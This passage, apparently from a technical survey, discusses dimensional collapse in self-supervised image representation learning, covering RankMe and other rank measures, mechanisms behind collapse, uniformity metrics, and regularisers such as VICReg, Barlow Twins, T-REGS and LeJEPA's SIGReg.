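In 2026, Mordacq and colleagues found a similar contrast between methods. When they used RankMe to choose among all their VICReg models, they got the best one, with 69.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Among their I-JEPA models, using RankMe gave one with 61.9%, while choosing the lowest intrinsic dimension gave one with 66.4%. They suggest that RankMe suits VICReg because VICReg's loss directly rewards high effective rank, and that dimensional collapse is less of a concern for I-JEPA.

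#### Comparisons across many models

Arputharaj and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 260 pretrained vision models and six datasets. They computed RankMe on representations, since public model collections rarely include the projector. Across all models, the rank correlation between RankMe and linear-classifier accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.46. Among models of the same architecture family, such as ResNets or vision transformers, the correlation was significantly positive in 23 of 24 cases, often above 0.7.

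Much of the correlation in those 24 results may reflect the size of the models rather than how evenly they use their dimensions, which would weaken the evidence for RankMe. Larger models tend to have better accuracy and wider representations, and a wider representation can have a higher effective rank. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided effective rank by the number of dimensions, only one of the 24 correlations remained significantly positive, and eight became significantly negative.

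For the 32 self-supervised models, RankMe correlated significantly with accuracy on only two of the six datasets, while stable rank did so on all six, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.89. Both measures are computed from the same spectrum, so whether rank appears to predict accuracy can depend on the formula.

Other recent results are mixed. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) cites earlier work in which a version of RankMe for speech correlated well with performance on later tasks. In *IConE* (2026), Almpanakis and Kreshuk report that their method for very small batches of biomedical images had higher rank and better accuracy than its competitors. This is weak evidence that rank predicts accuracy, because it compares different methods, which Garrido and colleagues advise against. IConE's representations also had higher intrinsic dimension, whereas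 Mordacq and colleagues found that better models usually had lower intrinsic dimension.

In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026), sorting four encoders by effective rank gave a different order than sorting them by how well they detected disease. The encoders were pretrained with different methods, so this result does not contradict RankMe's narrower claim about runs of a single method.

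#### Rank can rise while an encoder gets worse

Accuracy on later tasks is an indirect test of what an encoder has kept. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, used synthetic images, each produced by a particle-detector simulator from three known numbers, two for the shape of a particle shower and one for its energy. Kakati trained the encoders with a reduced version of LeJEPA, a joint-embedding method that pushes embeddings towards a standard normal distribution. Both views of a training pair shared all three numbers, so the loss did not reward discarding them.

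At each checkpoint, Kakati fitted a linear model to predict the three numbers from the frozen representations and measured the share of the numbers' variance it explained on new images. In nine of ten standard runs, this share rose and then fell by 0.14 to 0.28. In nearly all the declining runs, the encoder lost the same combination of the three numbers, while other combinations remained easy to predict.

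RankMe rose from before the decline to the end of training in all 13 declining runs that Kakati examined in detail. With the mean subtracted, both RankMe and the participation ratio still rose in 11 of the 13. The embeddings had not collapsed, since their effective rank stayed above 15.9 out of a possible 16 in the typical run. Explained variance was a median of 0.21 lower at the checkpoint with the highest RankMe than at the best checkpoint. The median gap was the same when choosing the checkpoint by LiDAR or taking the last one.

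The decline also appeared with predictors more flexible than the linear model, but Kakati notes that some untested predictor might still recover the lost numbers. The experiment used small encoders and a single image generator, so it does not show how often this happens with photographs. Still, it is a counterexample to treating a rising rank as evidence that an encoder is retaining what it has learned, even within a single training run.

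### What rank says about distance awareness

None of these studies tested whether the representations of unfamiliar inputs lie far from those of familiar ones. Garrido and colleagues call their datasets other than ImageNet "out-of-distribution", but they trained a new classifier on labelled images from each dataset. For the car photographs, this tests whether the representations separate one model of car from another, not whether they lie far from those of the pretraining images.

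Their results with nearest-neighbour classifiers are more relevant because these classifiers use distances directly. RankMe predicted the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers about as well as that of linear ones, and Garrido and colleagues take this as a sign that RankMe also reflects how well the encoder preserves distances. But a nearest-neighbour classifier can be accurate if images of the same class are close together. A test containing only images of birds would not show whether the encoder also places images of lorries among them.

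Effective rank would not reveal the overlap either, because the spectrum of the birds' features does not depend on where the lorries' features lie. Computing effective rank separately for the lorries would not help, because both values could be high even if the two sets of features occupied the same region.

Two encoders with identical spectra can place the same unfamiliar photograph at very different distances from the training data. Suppose one outputs species and background from the earlier bird example, with variances 1 and 4, and another outputs species and tint, with tint scaled so that the variances are also 1 and 4. Both have an effective rank of 1.89. The photograph with a background value of 10 is 10.5 times as far from the training data as a typical photograph in the first encoder's features, but only half as far as a typical one in the second encoder's.

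Noise can raise the effective rank while making unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. An encoder that outputs species, background and tint at their original scales has an effective rank of 2.89, and the unfamiliar photograph is 7.6 times as far from the training data as a typical one. Adding ten outputs that respond only to grain in the camera sensor, each independent of the others and with variance 1, raises the effective rank to 12.7. If the unfamiliar photograph has ordinary grain, its expected distance is then 127, compared with 34 for a typical photograph, so the ratio falls to 3.7. Arputharaj and colleagues similarly argue that RankMe correlates weakly with accuracy because entropy cannot distinguish useful variance from noise.

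LiDAR would discount the grain if the augmentations changed it from view to view. But it would also discount tint when the augmentations change colours, even though an odd tint may be what makes a photograph unfamiliar.

Rescaling one of the encoder's outputs has almost no effect on LiDAR, because it changes the variance between images and the variance between views by the same factor. The encoder that shrinks background to one hundredth therefore has practically the same LiDAR as one that keeps it at full size, even though background barely affects distances in the first encoder.

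## How training makes dimensions collapse

Jing and colleagues found that about 30 of the 128 singular values of a SimCLR network's embedding covariance matrix dropped to zero despite the negative examples, according to Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022), a summary by two of the researchers. They derived two possible causes from simplified networks. Augmentation can vary a property more than it varies in the data, and gradient descent on stacked layers can leave some directions weak even when the augmentation is mild.

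### Strong augmentation

The simplest case is a network that consists of a single matrix, $z = Wx$. Augmentation adds random noise to the input, and the loss is InfoNCE with squared distance in place of cosine similarity. Jing and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The matrix then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1$$

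$$\hat\Sigma_0 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^\top, \qquad \hat\Sigma_1 = \sum_i (1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i' - x_i)(x_i' - x_i)^\top$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are two views of image $i$. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the probability that the softmax in the loss assigns to image $j$ as the match for image $i$, and $\alpha_{ii}$ is the probability it assigns to the correct match. $\hat\Sigma_0$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between images, and $\hat\Sigma_1$ is a weighted covariance of the differences augmentation creates. Both give more weight to images the network still confuses.

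If $X$ is constant, the solution is $W(t) = W(0)\,e^{Xt}$. Along an eigenvector of $X$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, training multiplies the weights by $e^{\mu t}$. The weights therefore grow along directions with positive eigenvalues and shrink toward zero along directions with negative ones, where the embeddings stop varying.

For the bird photographs, let the data matrix be diag(1, 4, 2) for species, background and tint. Let the augmentation recolour photographs so strongly that its matrix is diag(0, 0, 5). Then $X$ is diag(1, 4, −3), and at $t = 1$ the weights have changed by these factors:

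| Property | Eigenvalue of $X$ | Factor at $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 1 | 2.7 |
| Background | 4 | 55 |
| Tint | −3 | 0.05 |

If $W$ starts as the identity, the gap between the features of two photographs whose tints differ by 10 shrinks to 0.5, and then to about 0.001 by $t = 3$. Tint nearly disappears from the features because it varies more under augmentation than it does between photographs.

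The embeddings also vary much less along species than along background. At $t = 1$ their variance is about 7.4 along species and 11,900 along background, a ratio of about 0.06%. If a dimension counts as collapsed when its variance is below 0.1% of the largest eigenvalue, species would count as collapsed, even though its weights grew.

This calculation and Jing and colleagues' theorem both hold $X$ fixed, but in real training $X$ changes at every step because the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on the embeddings. As the embeddings spread out, the network confuses fewer images, both matrices shrink, and growth slows. Jing and colleagues also simulated a 16-dimensional linear network, adding noise to eight of the dimensions. When the noise was strong enough, some of the singular values of $W$ vanished. They expect the same kind of effect in nonlinear networks, but there the threshold for strong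 augmentation would depend on the network's capacity and on more than the two covariances.

#### Does the noise cancel out?

In *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022) dispute this explanation and argue that InfoNCE causes no collapse in the setting that Jing and colleagues studied. In their analysis, every view carries augmentation noise, including the views of different photographs that the loss pushes apart. Noise in tint therefore adds to the repulsion between different photographs as well as to the attraction between views of the same photograph. When the weights are small, these effects cancel exactly. In the bird example, the entry for tint becomes 2 + 5 − 5 = 2, so the weights on tint grow.

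This objection is to the claim that strong augmentation gives $X$ negative eigenvalues, and the formula for $X$ can hold even if the objection is right. The calculation above got a negative eigenvalue by leaving the noise out of the data matrix.

Ziyin and colleagues find that collapse returns when training includes weight decay or normalisation, both of which are common. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, eliminates any direction in which the data vary less than the strength of the decay, regardless of the augmentation. Normalising the embeddings to a fixed average length means they can extend further in one direction only by extending less in others, and sufficiently strong augmentation can then always collapse the directions it affects. SimCLR normalises its embeddings, so strong augmentation may well collapse dimensions in practice, though not for the reason Jing and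 colleagues gave.

Ziyin and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 network trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, with both normalisation and weight decay. They rescaled the larger half and the smaller half of the last layer's singular values separately and mapped how the loss changed. As they strengthened the augmentation, the minimum of the loss moved from no collapse to dimensional collapse and then to complete collapse. This agrees with their linear theory, but they tested only one network on one dataset.

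### Implicit regularisation

The second mechanism needs at least two layers. Let $z = W_2 W_1 x$, and suppose that augmentation is weak, so that all the eigenvalues of $X$ are positive. A single layer would then keep every direction. With two layers, the gradient for each matrix contains the other matrix:

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top W_2 W_1 X, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = W_2 W_1 X W_1^\top$$

A singular value decomposition describes each matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular directions, and another rotation. Jing and colleagues prove that the two layers align during training, so that the first layer's output directions come to match the directions along which the second layer stretches its input. The proof assumes that the product of the matrices never becomes zero and that each matrix ends up with distinct singular values.

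Once the layers have aligned, each direction evolves separately. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the stretches that the two layers apply to one direction, and $v$ is the matching input direction, then

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = \sigma_1 \sigma_2^2\,(v^\top X v), \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = \sigma_2 \sigma_1^2\,(v^\top X v)$$

If $v^\top X v$ were the same for a strong direction and a weak one, growth in proportion to $\sigma_1$ alone would preserve the ratio between them. The additional factor $\sigma_2^2$ makes the weak direction lag, because it is weak in both layers and its weakness in each layer slows its growth in the other.

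Suppose $X$ is held at the identity and both layers scale one direction by 1 and another by 0.1. The two-layer network then scales those directions by 1 and 0.01. The table compares this network with a single layer that starts from the same overall factors.

| | Strong direction | Weak direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| One layer, $t = 0.45$ | 1.57 | 0.0157 | 100 |
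| Two layers, $t = 0.45$ | 10 | 0.0101 | 991 |

In the two-layer network, the weak direction has barely grown while the strong one has grown tenfold. If $X$ stayed fixed, the strong direction would become infinite at $t = 0.5$. In real training, $X$ shrinks as the images become easier to tell apart, which stops this growth. But it can also keep the weak directions from growing, because once the strong directions separate the training images, the loss does little to strengthen the others.

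This mechanism therefore makes some singular values lag behind the others. None of them decreases, and the rank is low only if small values count as zero. In Jing and colleagues' simulation, with two 16 × 16 matrices, the lowest few singular values stayed much smaller than the rest. Ziyin and colleagues' objection does not apply to this mechanism, because they analysed the location of the loss's minima, not the path that training takes. They name training dynamics as a possible separate cause of collapse.

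Which directions fall behind depends on the initial weights and on how much the data vary, not on whether a property would help to identify an unfamiliar input. A property that hardly varies among the training photographs has a small $v^\top X v$, so its direction is more likely to fall behind, even though an extreme value of that property may be what makes a new photograph unfamiliar.

### What the projector does

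Both derivations concern embeddings, but SimCLR's representations also collapse without a projector. Jing and colleagues use their second mechanism to explain part of the projector's effect.

If adjacent layers align anyway, a linear projector does not need to learn a rotation, because the encoder's last layer can rotate to match it. A diagonal matrix, which only rescales coordinates, should work about as well. And if training drives the projector towards low rank, it may as well have low rank from the start. The researchers tested both ideas by training SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs with different projectors and then fitting a linear classifier to the representations:

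| Projector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Linear, constrained to be orthogonal | 52.2% |
| Linear, diagonal and trainable | 60.2% |
| Linear, trainable | 61.1% |
| Linear, low-rank and fixed | 62.3% |
| DirectCLR (low-rank, diagonal and fixed) | 62.7% |
| Nonlinear, two layers | 66.5% |

An orthogonal projector adds almost nothing to accuracy. It can only rotate or reflect vectors, so it cannot shrink some directions relative to others. Projectors that can do this, or that have low rank by design, add about 9 to 11 percentage points. This fits the idea that a linear projector helps because collapse happens in the projector instead of the encoder.

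DirectCLR, the method that Jing and colleagues propose, has no separate projector. It computes the loss on only the first $d_0$ of the representation's 2,048 coordinates. The other coordinates receive no gradient directly, but they still carry information because the encoder's last block has a residual connection. The gradient from the first $d_0$ coordinates passes back through the block's nonlinear layers to all 2,048 channels of the block's input. The residual connection then carries those trained channels forward into every coordinate of the representation.

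DirectCLR beats a trainable linear projector but remains 3.8 points behind SimCLR's usual nonlinear one. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse in the representations. They add that DirectCLR also relies on a kind of nonlinear projector, the last block of the encoder.

#### Collapse in the last layer

Manna and colleagues give a different account, in which rank falls mainly in the layer whose output is used to compute the loss. This is the encoder's last layer when there is no projector. Adding a projector moves the drop in rank to the projector's last layer, so the encoder avoids it.

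Their main evidence is a layer-by-layer comparison of spectra on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Removing the projector caused a clear collapse in the encoder's last layer but barely changed the spectrum of the layer before it. On the two CIFAR datasets, some of the last layer's channels also had weights very close to zero when there was no projector.

The paper supports this with a short proof that starts from the covariance formula for a linear encoder, $C_z = W C_x W^\top$, where $W$ is now the weight matrix of the last layer. If the layer's input varies in every direction but its output has no variance in some direction, the layer's weights must be the cause.

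The proof treats the layers as linear and omits activation functions, batch normalisation and residual connections. It also covers only variance that is exactly zero. When the variance is small but not zero, the cause could be small weights, a mismatch between the directions of adjacent layers, or an input that already varies little in the relevant direction. Manna and colleagues point out that the output spectrum alone is not enough to distinguish these causes. They also report that the input to the last layer usually varies far more in some directions than in others, which makes the third cause plausible.

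If shrinking weights in the last layer do the damage, preventing the shrinkage should help. Manna and colleagues added a penalty, $\|WW^\top - I\|^2$, that keeps the last layer close to orthogonal. They compared it with WeRank, an earlier method that applies a similar penalty to every layer:

| Training set-up | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projector | 84.5% | 52.8% | 45.8% |
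| No projector, penalty on all layers | 84.9% | 52.6% | 44.7% |
| No projector, penalty on the last layer | 85.1% | 53.1% | 46.8% |
| Projector, no penalty | 86.1% | 56.3% | – |

The last-layer penalty helps slightly in all three cases. On CIFAR-100, removing the projector lowers the score by 3.5 points, and the penalty recovers 0.3 of them. The shrinking of last-layer weights is therefore at most a small part of what the projector prevents, unless the penalty only partly corrects it.

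Manna and colleagues also tested whether the projector helps merely by limiting how much information reaches the loss. They removed it and held some of the encoder's 512 outputs at zero during training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.2% with 312 outputs at zero and 84.7% with only 32 at zero, the latter close to the result with no projector and no restriction. Restricting the outputs this way did not reproduce the projector's benefit. Their account is more precise about where the collapse occurs than about why, and they leave the underlying cause to future work.

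### Training without negatives

BYOL and SimSiam use a predictor and a stop-gradient instead of negatives. The predictor is a small network that predicts one view's embedding from the other's. The stop-gradient makes training treat the embedding being predicted as a constant, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the prediction.

A one-dimensional example shows why both matter. Let $z$ be one coordinate of an embedding, the same for both views, and let the predictor multiply it by $p$. The loss is $\frac12(pz - z)^2$, where the second $z$ is the target. Gradient descent changes $z$ as follows:

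| Set-up | $dz/dt$ | Result for $0 < p < 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor and stop-gradient | $p(1-p)\,z$ | $z$ grows |
| Predictor, no stop-gradient | $-(1-p)^2 z$ | $z$ shrinks to zero |
| No predictor ($p = 1$) | 0 | $z$ does not change |

Without the stop-gradient, training can easily reduce the error by shrinking the embedding. The stop-gradient treats the target as fixed, so a prediction that is too small pushes the embedding outwards. *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL* (2022) derives the same factors, $-(1-p)^2$ and 0, for the last two cases in linear networks. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) had already proved, in *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, that removing the stop-gradient makes the representations collapse in a simple linear network.

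Dimensional collapse can still occur with both devices in place. Tian and colleagues observed some eigenvalues growing during training while others shrank to zero. The one-dimensional example behaves this way if it includes weight decay of strength $\rho$, so that $dz/dt = (p(1-p) - \rho)\,z$, and if $p$ is larger in directions where the embeddings vary more. With $\rho = 0.09$, directions where $p$ starts between 0.1 and 0.9 grow until $p$ reaches 0.9, while directions where it starts below 0.1 shrink to zero. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, every direction shrinks to zero if $\rho$ is larger than that.

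Real networks do not always collapse completely. *Feature Normalization Prevents Collapse of Non-contrastive Learning Dynamics* (2023) argues that Tian and colleagues' analysis may not explain how training avoids collapse under strong regularisation, because most such theories omit the normalisation of embeddings. In the paper's synthetic model, normalisation prevents complete collapse. The choice of loss also changes the predicted effects of removing the stop-gradient or the predictor. With cosine similarity instead of squared distance, the linear analysis in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL* predicts that removing the stop-gradient makes the largest eigenvalue diverge, so one direction would dominate. It also predicts that removing the predictor does not cause collapse.

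That last prediction is hard to reconcile with SimSiam, which needs both devices, according to *Link Prediction with Non-Contrastive Learning* (2022). The same paper describes an earlier finding that the predictor often matters only during training and ends up close to the identity, which corresponds to $p = 1$ in the example. But in BGRL, a related method for graphs, the predictor usually stayed well away from the identity, and no single linear model accounts for all these results.

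#### A minimal model of collapse

*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) leaves out the network and lets the vectors move directly. Each class has a label vector $v_i$, and the loss pulls each training sample's vector towards the label vector of its class. The label vectors can also move, so the loss would be zero if every vector were the same. But the classes do not collapse when every sample clearly belongs to one class. The sample vectors and label vector of each class meet at a point that depends on where they started, and nothing pulls different classes together.

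Now let a fraction $r$ of the samples fit every class equally well, like bird photographs too blurred to show the species. Yao and colleagues call these samples frustrated. They settle at the average $\bar v$ of all the label vectors and pull each label towards it. Training can then come to rest only if

$$v_i = (1-r)\,v_i + r\,\bar v$$

which requires every $v_i$ to equal $\bar v$. The classes merge at a rate proportional to $r$. If 5% of the samples are frustrated, collapse is about 20 times slower than the initial fitting. This would explain why accuracy first rises and then falls, as the researchers observed when they trained networks with movable labels on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

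They then add a matrix $W$ that maps samples to labels and labels to samples, together with a stop-gradient. At rest, the label vectors satisfy

$$W^2 v_i = (1-r)\,v_i + r\,\bar v$$

Averaging over the classes gives $W^2 \bar v = \bar v$, and subtracting this leaves

$$W^2 (v_i - \bar v) = (1-r)(v_i - \bar v)$$

The classes can therefore stay apart, but only along directions in which $W^2$ has the eigenvalue $1-r$. They merge along directions with eigenvalue 1. Adding $W$ without the stop-gradient does not keep the classes apart, because that would require a certain matrix to have a squared eigenvalue of $1/(1-r)$, which is more than 1, and Yao and colleagues prove that none of its squared eigenvalues can exceed 1.

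In simulations with the stop-gradient, the eigenvalues of $W^2$ ended up near 0, 1 and $1-r$. So even when the stop-gradient prevents complete collapse, the classes may remain separate in only some directions.

The model uses labels, which self-supervised training lacks. Yao and colleagues note that treating each image as its own label turns it into a model of matching views, but their experiments all used classes. They also leave out weight decay and momentum, and all the clear samples of a class end up at exactly the same point, which does not happen with real images. The results show that ambiguous samples can cause collapse and how a stop-gradient can counter it, but they don't show how much of the collapse in BYOL or SimSiam comes from ambiguous samples.

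### When collapse is harmless or useful

Features can have low rank without losing information. Ziyin and colleagues argue that dimensional collapse is neutral in itself and can improve performance on a later task if it removes information that task does not need.

Multiplying the repulsive part of InfoNCE by a constant $\beta$ below 1 stops the augmentation noise from canceling. A direction then collapses if its data variance is less than $(1-\beta)$ times its augmentation variance. Tests with $\beta = \frac12$ used inputs with two features, only one of which determined the answer. Collapse reduced the error of a linear model fitted to the representations when the augmentation varied only the irrelevant feature, but increased it when the augmentation varied both features equally.

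The bird photographs illustrate both outcomes. With $\beta = \frac12$ and an augmentation that varies only tint, with variance 5, tint has a net strength of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and collapses. The features keep species and background, so a species classifier loses nothing it needs. If the augmentation instead varies all three properties with variance 5, the net strengths are −1.5 for species, 1.5 for background and −0.5 for tint. The features then keep only the background and contain no information about species for the classifier to use.

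Even the first case makes it harder to detect unfamiliar inputs, because a photograph whose only abnormality is its tint would get the same embedding as an ordinary one.

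## Uniformity and isotropy as measures and as training targets

Negatives and stop-gradients can prevent complete collapse, but neither guarantees that embeddings use every dimension. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how evenly embeddings fill the space, and several methods add a loss that pushes the embeddings towards a chosen spread-out distribution. Such a loss can raise the rank of the embeddings, but it doesn't specify which properties of the input the extra dimensions should encode.

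### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, separated two effects of contrastive training. Alignment is how close the embeddings of two views of one image are. Uniformity is how evenly embeddings spread over the unit sphere. Let $u$ and $u^+$ be the normalised embeddings of two views of the same image, and let $v$ be the embedding of an independently drawn image. The two measures are

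$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|u - u^+\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{unif}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, \exp(-2\|u - v\|^2)$$

Lower is better for both. If every image has the same embedding, both equal 0, which is perfect alignment and the worst possible uniformity.

The InfoNCE loss combines the two. With $K$ negatives, subtract $\log K$ from the loss and let $K$ grow. The result approaches

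$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}[u^\top u^+] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_u \log \mathbb{E}_v \exp(u^\top v/\tau)$$

For unit vectors, $\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2u^\top v$, so the left term is the alignment measure up to constants. The right term contains the same kind of exponential as the uniformity measure, with $1/(2\tau)$ in place of 2, but takes the logarithm before averaging over $u$. Wang and Isola prove that perfect alignment minimises the left term, and that a perfectly uniform distribution minimises the right term if some encoder can produce one. The difference between the finite loss and this limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$.

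Often no encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity. If bird photographs vary in only three ways, a smooth encoder cannot spread them over a whole sphere in 128 dimensions. Perfect alignment also maps each image to a single point, so a finite set of images gives finitely many points, which cannot cover a sphere. Real training therefore stops at some compromise, and the theorem does not show which dimensions that compromise leaves unused.

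### Why the measure barely registers dimensional collapse

In a space with many dimensions, two random unit vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between them is close to 2 and the uniformity measure is close to −4. For points spread evenly over a sphere in $r$ dimensions, the measure is approximately $-4 + 8/r$ when $r$ is large. It is −3.94 for 128 dimensions and −3.88 if the points are spread evenly over only 64 of them. The SimCLR network in which Jing and colleagues found about 30 vanished singular values would score about −3.92 if its embeddings were spread evenly over the other 98 dimensions.

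Close pairs affect the measure much more. If an encoder spreads most images evenly over the 128-dimensional sphere but maps 3.6% of them to a single point, the measure rises to −3.88, the same value as when half the dimensions are lost.

In *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) set four requirements for a measure of uniformity. Reordering the vectors or duplicating every vector should not change it, while copying every coordinate or appending zeros to every vector should make it worse. They prove that Wang and Isola's measure meets only the reordering requirement. Appending zeros leaves all distances unchanged, and so does copying every coordinate once the vectors are normalised again. Duplicating every vector adds pairs at distance zero. For 256 random points in 128 dimensions, this raises the measure from about −3.94 to −3.84, a larger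 change than losing half the dimensions causes.

Fang and colleagues' two requirements about coordinates concern how features use the space, not how much information they keep. A measure that meets these requirements must penalise appending zeros to the feature vectors, even though doing so loses no information. This penalty makes sense in a training target, where unused dimensions are wasted capacity, but less sense in a measure of what a trained encoder has kept.

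#### The Wasserstein measure

Fang and colleagues propose the quadratic Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into another. They approximate the uniform distribution on the sphere in $m$ dimensions by a Gaussian with variance $1/m$ in every direction, which their simulations suggest is reasonable from about 16 dimensions. They also treat the embeddings as Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The distance is then

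$$\mathcal{W}_2 = \sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + 1 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \frac{2}{\sqrt{m}}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{1/2})}$$

For embeddings of length 1, $\|\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) = 1$, so the distance depends only on $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{1/2})$, the sum of the standard deviations along the eigenvectors. If the embeddings spread evenly over $r$ of the $m$ dimensions, the distance equals $\sqrt{2 - 2\sqrt{r/m}}$. The table compares the two measures for $m = 128$. Lower is better for both.

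| Dimensions in use | Wang and Isola's measure | Wasserstein measure |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.94 | 0.00 |
| 64 | −3.88 | 0.77 |
| 32 | −3.75 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −3.51 | 1.14 |
| 2 | −1.58 | 1.32 |
| None (a single point) | 0.00 | 1.41 |

Losing half the dimensions moves the Wasserstein measure more than halfway from its best value to its worst. Fang and colleagues added the measure to existing methods as an extra loss and reported better accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

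The formula uses only the mean and covariance, so, like measures of rank, it doesn't show how much input information the features keep. The earlier encoder that turns tint into 128 sines and cosines keeps only tint, yet after normalisation its Wasserstein measure is 0, the best possible value. Wang and Isola's measure is −3.76 for this encoder, about the same as for points spread over 32 dimensions. This measure partly reflects the problem because photographs with similar tints lie close together on the curve.

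### Losses on variance and covariance

Training can also target the covariance matrix directly. VICReg, as Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization*, sets a minimum for the variance of each coordinate and penalises covariance between coordinates. If $s_j$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $j$ over a batch and $C$ is the covariance matrix, the two terms are

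$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{var}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j} \max(0,\, 1 - s_j), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cov}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2$$

A third term, the squared distance between the embeddings of two views, aligns the views. The variance term alone would allow dimensional collapse, because it is zero for two coordinates with variance 1 even if their correlation is 0.99. The covariance term in that case is 0.98. On its own, however, the covariance term would allow complete collapse, because a constant embedding has zero covariance.

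Barlow Twins uses the correlations between two views. Let $R_{ij}$ be the correlation, over a batch, between coordinate $i$ of one view's embedding and coordinate $j$ of the other's. The loss is

$$\sum_i (1 - R_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} R_{ij}^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. The diagonal part makes each coordinate agree across views, and the off-diagonal part removes redundancy between coordinates.

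This loss favours filling the dimensions with properties that augmentation does not change. Suppose tint has variance 2 between photographs, and augmentation adds independent noise with variance 5 to each view. A coordinate that copies tint has a correlation of 2/7, or about 0.29, between views and a diagonal penalty of 0.51, while one that copies species, which augmentation does not change, has no diagonal penalty.

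In *T-REGS*, Mordacq, Loiseaux and colleagues (2025) point out that covariance penalties cannot detect clusters of embeddings. For example, both VICReg terms above are zero when the embeddings form equal clusters at the four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The researchers also object to the Wasserstein measure because its matrix square root can be numerically unstable.

T-REGS instead connects the embeddings in a batch by the shortest possible tree and trains the network to make that tree longer. Another term keeps the embeddings near the unit sphere. Only embeddings joined by an edge of the tree repel each other. Mordacq and colleagues prove that the tree is longest when a small batch forms a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart, and that uniform distributions are optimal for large samples. This loss would penalise the tint encoder, because the tree stays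 short when the points lie on a curve.

### LeJEPA and the isotropic Gaussian

The losses described so far encourage an even spread of embeddings to prevent collapse. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in *LeJEPA* that the isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution for embeddings when the downstream task is unknown.

Their argument begins with a linear model that predicts a target $y$ from the embeddings $Z$ by minimising $\|y - Z\beta\|^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|^2$. The penalty $\lambda$ shrinks the predictions, and it shrinks them most along directions in which the embeddings vary little. Suppose the embeddings consist of species, background and tint, with variances 1, 4 and 2, and compare them with a version rescaled so that each has variance 7/3. If $\lambda$ equals the number of training examples, the penalty removes these shares of the true signal:

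| Property to predict | Variances 1, 4, 2 | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 50% | 30% |
| Background | 20% | 30% |
| Tint | 33% | 30% |

Equal variances reduce the largest loss from 50% to 30%. Balestriero and LeCun prove more generally that whenever the variances are unequal, some task has a larger bias than it would with equal variances.

They also prove that without the penalty, equal variances minimise the total variance of the fitted coefficients. In the example, that total is proportional to 1 + ¼ + ½ = 1.75 with unequal variances and to about 1.29 with equal ones. But the two versions would give identical predictions, because least squares without a penalty can undo any invertible rescaling. Whitening the features after training would also equalise the variances, unless some directions had collapsed entirely.

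A distribution can have equal variances without being Gaussian. The argument for a Gaussian comes from nonlinear predictors, such as one that averages the labels of all training points within a fixed radius. If the density of training points is higher on one side of a new point, the average gives more weight to labels from that side. The resulting bias depends on how steeply the density changes, and Balestriero and LeCun prove that an isotropic Gaussian minimises this bias among distributions with the same overall variance.

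The theorem is about the vectors the predictor is fitted to. For later tasks, these are usually the representations, which may not be Gaussian even if the embeddings are perfectly Gaussian.

#### How SIGReg works

Comparing a batch with a Gaussian directly is difficult in hundreds of dimensions. Sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), the loss that LeJEPA uses to enforce its target, reduces the problem to many one-dimensional comparisons:

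1. Draw random unit vectors $a_1, \ldots, a_M$, called slices.
2. Project the $N$ embeddings in the batch onto each slice, which gives $N$ numbers $a^\top z_i$ per slice.
3. Compare those numbers with a standard normal distribution.
4. Average the results over the slices, and draw new slices at the next training step.

The justification is the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions are the same if their projections onto every direction are the same. For the comparison, SIGReg uses the Epps–Pulley test,

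$$T(a) = N \int \Big| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{i}t\,a^\top z_i} - e^{-t^2/2} \Big|^2 w(t)\, dt$$

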